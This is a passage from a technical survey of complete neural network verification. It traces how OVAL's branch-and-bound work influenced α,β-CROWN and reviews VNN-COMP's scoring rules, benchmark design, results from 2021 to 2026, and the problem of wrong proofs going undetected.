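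*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* presents Oliva, a tool that estimates how likely each subproblem is to contain a counterexample and explores the most likely ones first. One version sometimes deliberately picks a less likely subproblem, so that a misleading estimate doesn't keep the search in the wrong part of the tree. Across 690 problems, the largest speedups on individual problems were 25 times on MNIST and 80 times on CIFAR-10. A better order helps mainly when a counterexample exists.

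*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) also addresses ReLU branching, choosing which ReLU to split based on the error that the relaxation introduces at each one.

### How much came from OVAL

The papers clearly document OVAL's influence on the search procedure. Xu and colleagues mark in colour where their algorithm differs from OVAL's 2018 branch-and-bound algorithm. Wang and colleagues say they follow the same framework, and they name BaBSR's score and Filtered Smart Branching as methods they use. The MN-BaB paper credits OVAL's 2020 journal paper with successfully applying branch and bound to neural networks.

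A citation shows only that the authors knew the work, and they might have reached the same design without it. Shiqi Wang and Suman Jana, who worked on both α-CROWN and β-CROWN, had helped write two earlier branch-and-bound verifiers, ReluVal and Neurify. OVAL's 2018 paper gave this kind of search a common description, but the α,β-CROWN researchers also had their own experience with it.

The evidence for Filtered Smart Branching is stronger, because Wang and colleagues measured its effect. Without it, β-CROWN would have taken almost twice as long on the base network. The rule adapts strong branching, which researchers working on the travelling salesman problem used in 1995. OVAL approximated strong branching with a score that takes little compute and a few fast bounds.

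OVAL also supplied the main test bed. Xu and colleagues took their networks, properties and most of their baseline programs from the group's public code, and Wang and colleagues reused the same networks. This made direct comparisons possible, and it also meant that researchers developed several generations of verifiers on properties that Lu and Kumar had selected with BaBSR.

Batching is harder to attribute. OVAL's decomposition paper appeared in 2020, as did *Fast and Complete*, in which Xu and colleagues describe the OVAL paper as concurrent work. Wang and colleagues later cite both OVAL and their own group's earlier software for batching. The two groups probably developed it independently, since anyone who computes bounds on a GPU has a strong reason to process many subproblems together.

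Little of β-CROWN's bounding method comes from OVAL. Its lines and backward pass come from CROWN and the Wong–Kolter method, and Huan Zhang, who co-developed CROWN, and Zico Kolter also co-wrote the β-CROWN paper. The β multipliers come from standard Lagrangian duality, which OVAL also used, but Wang and colleagues derive them from the Wong–Kolter dual rather than from the decomposition. Cuts, like branch and bound itself, come from mixed-integer optimization.

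There is also no sign that α,β-CROWN contains OVAL's verifier code. Its developers built it on their own bound-propagation library, auto_LiRPA, and their list of its component methods includes none of OVAL's solvers. The clearest transfer of a bounding method was to OVAL, which added β-CROWN to its package and describes it there as a state-of-the-art solver for the Planet relaxation.

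## OVAL's benchmarks and code in the verification competition

Research groups usually test their own verifiers, and several of the comparisons so far relied on running times copied from other papers and measured on different machines. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, tests every tool on the same problems. OVAL contributed a set of problems to each of the first two competitions and entered its verifier in both.

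### Rules and scoring

Each problem consists of a network in an ONNX file, a property in a VNN-LIB file, and a time limit. The property describes a counterexample as a range of inputs together with a condition on the outputs. A tool has to find an input that fits this description or prove that none exists. Related problems form a benchmark, and the rules cap the sum of its time limits at six hours.

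The first competition was less formal. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reports that eight teams ran their tools on their own machines, which had 4 to 40 processors. The organizers named no winner, and the results weren't comparable because the hardware differed. Since 2021, the organizers have run all the tools themselves on rented Amazon machines, most of which cost about three dollars an hour. Each team chooses between machines with many processors and machines with a GPU.

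A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, up from 100 in 2021 and 2022. In 2021, the fastest tool on each problem got 2 extra points and the second fastest got 1, but the organizers dropped this bonus in 2025. The tool with the most points on a benchmark gets a score of 100, and the others get a proportional share. Tools are ranked by the sum of their benchmark scores.

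With a penalty of 150, guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than about 94% of the time. The penalty deters guessing less than this suggests, because a tool's score for a benchmark can't fall below zero. In 2026, a new tool, Agate, produced invalid counterexamples because of a bug. Its total on one benchmark was −97,530 points, which counted as 0.

Weighting benchmarks equally also makes each problem in a small benchmark worth more points. In 2021, one problem from OVAL's benchmark could add as many as 7.3 points to a tool's total, compared with 0.6 for an ACAS problem.

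### How OVAL chose its properties

OVAL's 2020 benchmark used Lu and Kumar's CIFAR-10 properties on the base, wide and deep networks, with each ε set near the limit of what BaBSR could solve. This removes trivial properties, but a property that is hard for BaBSR may be easy for a verifier that works differently, as MIPplanet's times on the "hard" group suggested.

The group changed the procedure for its 2021 benchmark, OVAL21. This has ten images for each of the same three networks, and the correct label has to beat all nine others. Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021), in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, describe two binary searches for each image. One finds the largest ε at which a standard gradient attack fails. The other finds the smallest ε at which bounds from the Planet relaxation, without any splits, fail to prove robustness. The benchmark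 then uses

ε = (smaller result)/3 + 2 × (larger result)/3.

The example network shows the effect when x ranges from −r to r instead of from −1 to 1. For r above 0.5, the Planet bound is 0.75 − r, so the relaxation stops proving the property at r = 0.75. The real output first reaches zero at x = 1.25, so no attack can succeed until r = 1.25. The formula gives r ≈ 1.08, where the property is true because the smallest output is 0.17. The Planet bound at that radius is −0.33, so a verifier that uses this relaxation has to split.

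OVAL chose a separate radius for each image because a fixed radius makes many properties too easy or too hard for every tool. Another 2021 benchmark, from the Marabou team, had this problem with fixed radii of 0.012 and 0.024 on CIFAR-10 images. Four tools each found counterexamples to more than 50 of its properties, but no tool except α,β-CROWN proved any property true, and it proved just one.

OVAL21 no longer depends on BaBSR, but its difficulty still depends on the chosen attack and relaxation. Verifiers that compute Planet bounds without splitting can prove few of its properties, if any, while a tighter relaxation might make some of them easy. A weak attack would also raise the radius, perhaps past the smallest radius at which a counterexample exists. The property would then be false but hard to disprove, which makes it a useful test but makes it less clear what the benchmark measures.

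### OVAL's entry in 2021

De Palma, Florian Jaeckle and Kumar entered the oval-bab code in the competition. It chose which ReLUs to split using OVAL's Filtered Smart Branching, and could split on inputs when a network had few of them. It computed bounds with β-CROWN, a method from its strongest competitor, the α,β-CROWN team, and switched to Active Set on harder properties.

OVAL, ERAN and α,β-CROWN ran on a machine with a V100 GPU and only eight virtual processors. VeriNet chose the machine with 48 virtual processors and no GPU. OVAL's code needed no commercial solver, which probably helped, since the other two GPU teams used Gurobi and both commented on the machine's weak processors.

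The table gives the scores of the top four of the twelve teams.

| Benchmark | OVAL | α,β-CROWN | VeriNet | ERAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS | 93.9 | 90.7 | 97.0 | 78.8 |
| OVAL21 | 100 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 52.4 |
| CIFAR-10, from the Marabou team | 97.8 | 100 | 86.9 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-10, residual networks | none | 100 | 88.0 | 80.6 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 87.6 | 100 | 92.7 | 84.7 |
| MNIST, ReLU and sigmoid | 36.9 | 100 | 87.8 | 70.1 |
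| MNIST, pooling layers | 98.6 | 100 | 82.4 | 98.4 |
| Database indexing | 67.1 | 100 | 81.9 | 80.2 |
| Total | 581.8 | 779.7 | 705.0 | 643.4 |

OVAL and ERAN tied for third place. ERAN starts faster without its GPU than with it. When the organizers subtracted the same startup time from all of ERAN's runs, its total fell to 581.1, just below OVAL's 582.0 under that method. None of OVAL's answers were judged wrong.

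OVAL finished 198 points behind the winner, α,β-CROWN, mostly because its code couldn't handle some of the networks. It skipped the residual networks, losing 100 points, and lost another 63 on the benchmark where half the properties concern a sigmoid network. On the other six benchmarks, OVAL scored 545 points and α,β-CROWN scored 580.

OVAL won on its own benchmark only because it was faster. Both OVAL and α,β-CROWN proved 12 of the 30 properties and found counterexamples to 2, but OVAL was fastest on 11 of them. The two tools would have tied under the current rules. The result therefore gives little sign that OVAL designed the benchmark to suit its verifier.

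### What became of the benchmarks

GCP-CROWN had solved all of the 2020 properties by 2022. OVAL21 was harder at first, and even the two tools that solved the most left 16 of its 30 properties undecided after 12 minutes on each.

OVAL21 is no longer a separate benchmark, but parts of it are still in use. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list it as one of four sources for a benchmark called Relusplitter. To create this benchmark, a program rewrites the networks in old problems so that their outputs stay the same but more ReLUs are ambiguous. For example, max(x + 2, 0) is always active for x between −1 and 1, so it needs no triangle relaxation. Replacing it with max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0) + 2 gives the same output but introduces two ambiguous ReLUs.

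In 2026, α,β-CROWN and a new tool, Vibecheck, each solved all 120 Relusplitter problems, including the rewritten ones. This suggests large progress in verifying OVAL's networks, although the benchmark uses only selected problems from OVAL21. OVAL did not enter the competition in 2022, 2025 or 2026.

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

In 2025, α,β-CROWN won with 1,567 of a possible 1,600 points, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430 and PyRAT with 1,228. The 2026 competition was larger, with 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. The table covers the main track of 24 benchmarks and 3,373 problems.

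| Tool | Score | Problems solved | Answers judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,279 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,814 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,150 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,056 | 1,776 | 1 |

The top four all use branch and bound. α,β-CROWN adds cuts and, for smaller networks, a mixed-integer solver. PyRAT computes its bounds with zonotopes, and NeuralSAT adds clause learning. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, also splits inputs and ReLUs. NNV instead computes the set of values each layer can produce.

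Vibecheck combines bound propagation, zonotopes and mixed-integer programming with a branch-and-bound solver that runs on a GPU. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. It scored within 3% of the winner, whose developers had worked on their tool for years.

Another new entry, Konstantin Kaulen's SuperSimple, tries a gradient attack and then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, without branching. The table compares the number of properties it proved with the number α,β-CROWN proved, which helps show how much branching contributes.

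| Benchmark | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Malware classification | 120 | 121 |
| ACAS | 54 | 139 |
| Text classification | 161 | 418 |
| Relusplitter | 28 | 96 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet | 0 | 139 |

SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN differ in more than branching. SuperSimple ran without a GPU, and α,β-CROWN also uses cuts and may use different settings for each benchmark. The gap in the last two rows is also exaggerated, because the benchmarks' proposers had removed images that plain CROWN could prove robust. Still, the malware classifiers hardly need a complete verifier, while most of the other benchmarks clearly do.

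The networks in 2026 ranged from about 100 parameters to about 138 million. The largest, an image classifier named VGG-16 with 150,528 input values, has been in the competition since 2022, so the maximum size hasn't grown in four years. The largest network in 2020 had about 856,000 parameters. Size is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 VGG-16 problems, some of which allow only one pixel to change, but it proved only 123 of 200 properties of two vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters.

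The properties have become more varied than those in OVAL's image benchmarks. Some concern the stability of a controller for a small drone, the limits of a power grid, or whether a filter recognizes every paraphrase of a medical question. A new version of VNN-LIB can also describe properties that involve several networks or several runs of one network, such as monotonicity, which compares a network's outputs on two inputs.

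### Tuning and the choice of problems

Teams may adjust their tools to each benchmark, and many successful tools have several modes and a large number of settings. Brix and colleagues warn that someone with a new problem may struggle to find good settings, so competition results can overstate the performance an ordinary user would get.

The organizers have partly addressed the risk of teams tuning their tools to the benchmarks. Teams choose their settings before they see the final test problems (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022, *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*). Random selection of those problems became compulsory in 2022. This prevents a team from tuning to particular images, but usually not to the networks, which it knows in advance. Brix and colleagues suggest generating random networks too. NeuralSAT's second place in 2025 is also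 reassuring, because its developers use no benchmark-specific settings.

The ranking also depends on which problems the competition includes. In 2021, nnenum came first on ACAS but scored only 18% on OVAL21 and finished eighth overall. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a thesis chapter from Leiden University, examines this more systematically, measuring both how many problems each verifier solves and how much it adds to a group of others. The best verifiers complemented one another strongly, and none was consistently ahead. The same was true in the 2022 competition, where nnenum and another verifier, PeregriNN, did well on fully connected networks but each solved many problems that the other could not. A user may therefore do better by running several verifiers than by picking the overall winner.

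Selecting hard problems also hides how common they are, so a score of 14 out of 30 on OVAL21 doesn't mean that a verifier can handle 47% of ordinary images. A 2026 benchmark by Kaulen deals with this better. Its six networks were trained with MTL-IBP, a method from the same 2023 paper as CC-IBP, by De Palma, Bunel, Kumar and others. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of these networks, for up to 1,000 seconds each, then sampled 60 of those properties from four bands of running time.

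Kaulen reports that only 5% of the original properties timed out, but these make up 30% of the benchmark. The selection again depends on one solver, α,β-CROWN, and should put that solver at a disadvantage because it includes properties on which the solver happened to be unlucky. α,β-CROWN still solved the most, 38 of the 60.

Easy benchmarks are a problem too. α,β-CROWN solved every problem in 13 of the 24 main benchmarks of 2026, so these can no longer show whether it is improving. Keeping a few hard benchmarks from year to year, as Brix and colleagues propose, would help, but one such set from 2020 had very few unsolved problems left by 2022.

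### Wrong answers that nobody catches

A wrong proof is the most serious error a verifier can make, and the competition often can't detect one. The organizers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they don't know the right answer for most properties that a tool declares true. In 2021, they compared the tools' answers and penalized any tool that disagreed with all the others. Since 2022, tools have had to supply any counterexample they report, and a valid one overrules any claimed proof.

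A wrong proof is penalized only if some tool finds a counterexample. On OVAL21 in 2021, NNV got credit for proving 16 properties, four more than any other tool. Its score implies two penalties, and five other tools found counterexamples to two properties, so NNV had probably declared both true. That casts doubt on the 16 proofs it got credit for, but no tool refuted them.

Something similar may have happened in 2026 on the vision transformers. A tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties were true, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may be right, but it proved only 35 properties on the CIFAR-100 networks, where α,β-CROWN proved 127. The vision transformer benchmark is a poor test of ACT's result because its designers had removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples.

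SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, samples inputs, searches for the extreme outputs, and reports a property as true if these look safe. It doesn't attempt proofs, and its developer describes such answers as unsound. It still got full marks on two benchmarks in 2026.

Rounding can also make a verifier give wrong answers even when its method is mathematically correct. Single-precision numbers, which many GPU tools use for speed, carry about seven significant digits, so 1 − 1.00000001 comes out as 0 instead of a small negative number. Such an error can turn a negative lower bound into one that seems to prove the property. Verifiers can guard against this by rounding every step in the safe direction, but Bak and colleagues note that this can be up to 64 times slower than ordinary single precision. ERAN rounded this way in 2021, except inside its linear-programming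 solver. Brix and colleagues believe that few or none of the tools entered up to 2022 were fully protected.

In 2025, the organizers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that fell short of a violation by up to a millionth. With the tolerance, more counterexamples counted and contradicted more claimed proofs, so SobolBox's wrong answers rose from 55 to 437 and CORA's from 2 to 20. The top four stayed in the same order.

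The 2026 rules are stricter about inputs, requiring a counterexample to lie exactly within the allowed range. If its output misses the condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it gets full points, but the counterexample can't count against a tool that claims a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since even the reference program that checks the outputs rounds its numbers.

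Such rules can change the ranking. NeuralSAT solved 963 of 1,080 problems in the text-classification benchmark, but 86 of its other answers were judged wrong, which reduced its score there to zero. Without the penalties for those answers, NeuralSAT would have beaten PyRAT to third place by about one point.

Benchmarks with known answers give a more direct test. One encodes logical formulas as ReLU networks, much like the construction used to prove that verification is NP-hard. Fifty of the formulas have a solution and 50 don't. SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers on this benchmark, and CORA gave one.

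SoundnessBench, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team, includes problems with built-in counterexamples designed to be difficult for ordinary gradient attacks to find. If a bug leads a verifier to wrongly prove that one of these problems has no counterexample, the built-in one exposes the mistake. The 2026 version has 60 problems.

| Tool | Proved | Counterexamples found | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
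| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

SuperSimple's gradient attack found none of the counterexamples, so they were hard to find with that kind of search. The published totals don't separate false proofs from missing or invalid counterexamples, so NeuralSAT's eight errors may not all be false proofs. The test also covers only two synthetic networks with standard layers, so a tool could pass it and still have a bug in how it handles transformers, for example.

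A more general remedy is to make verifiers produce proofs that a separate, simpler program can check. Marabou can already do this for the subproblems it rules out. Ladner and colleagues call such proofs a long-term goal for the competition, which doesn't yet require them.
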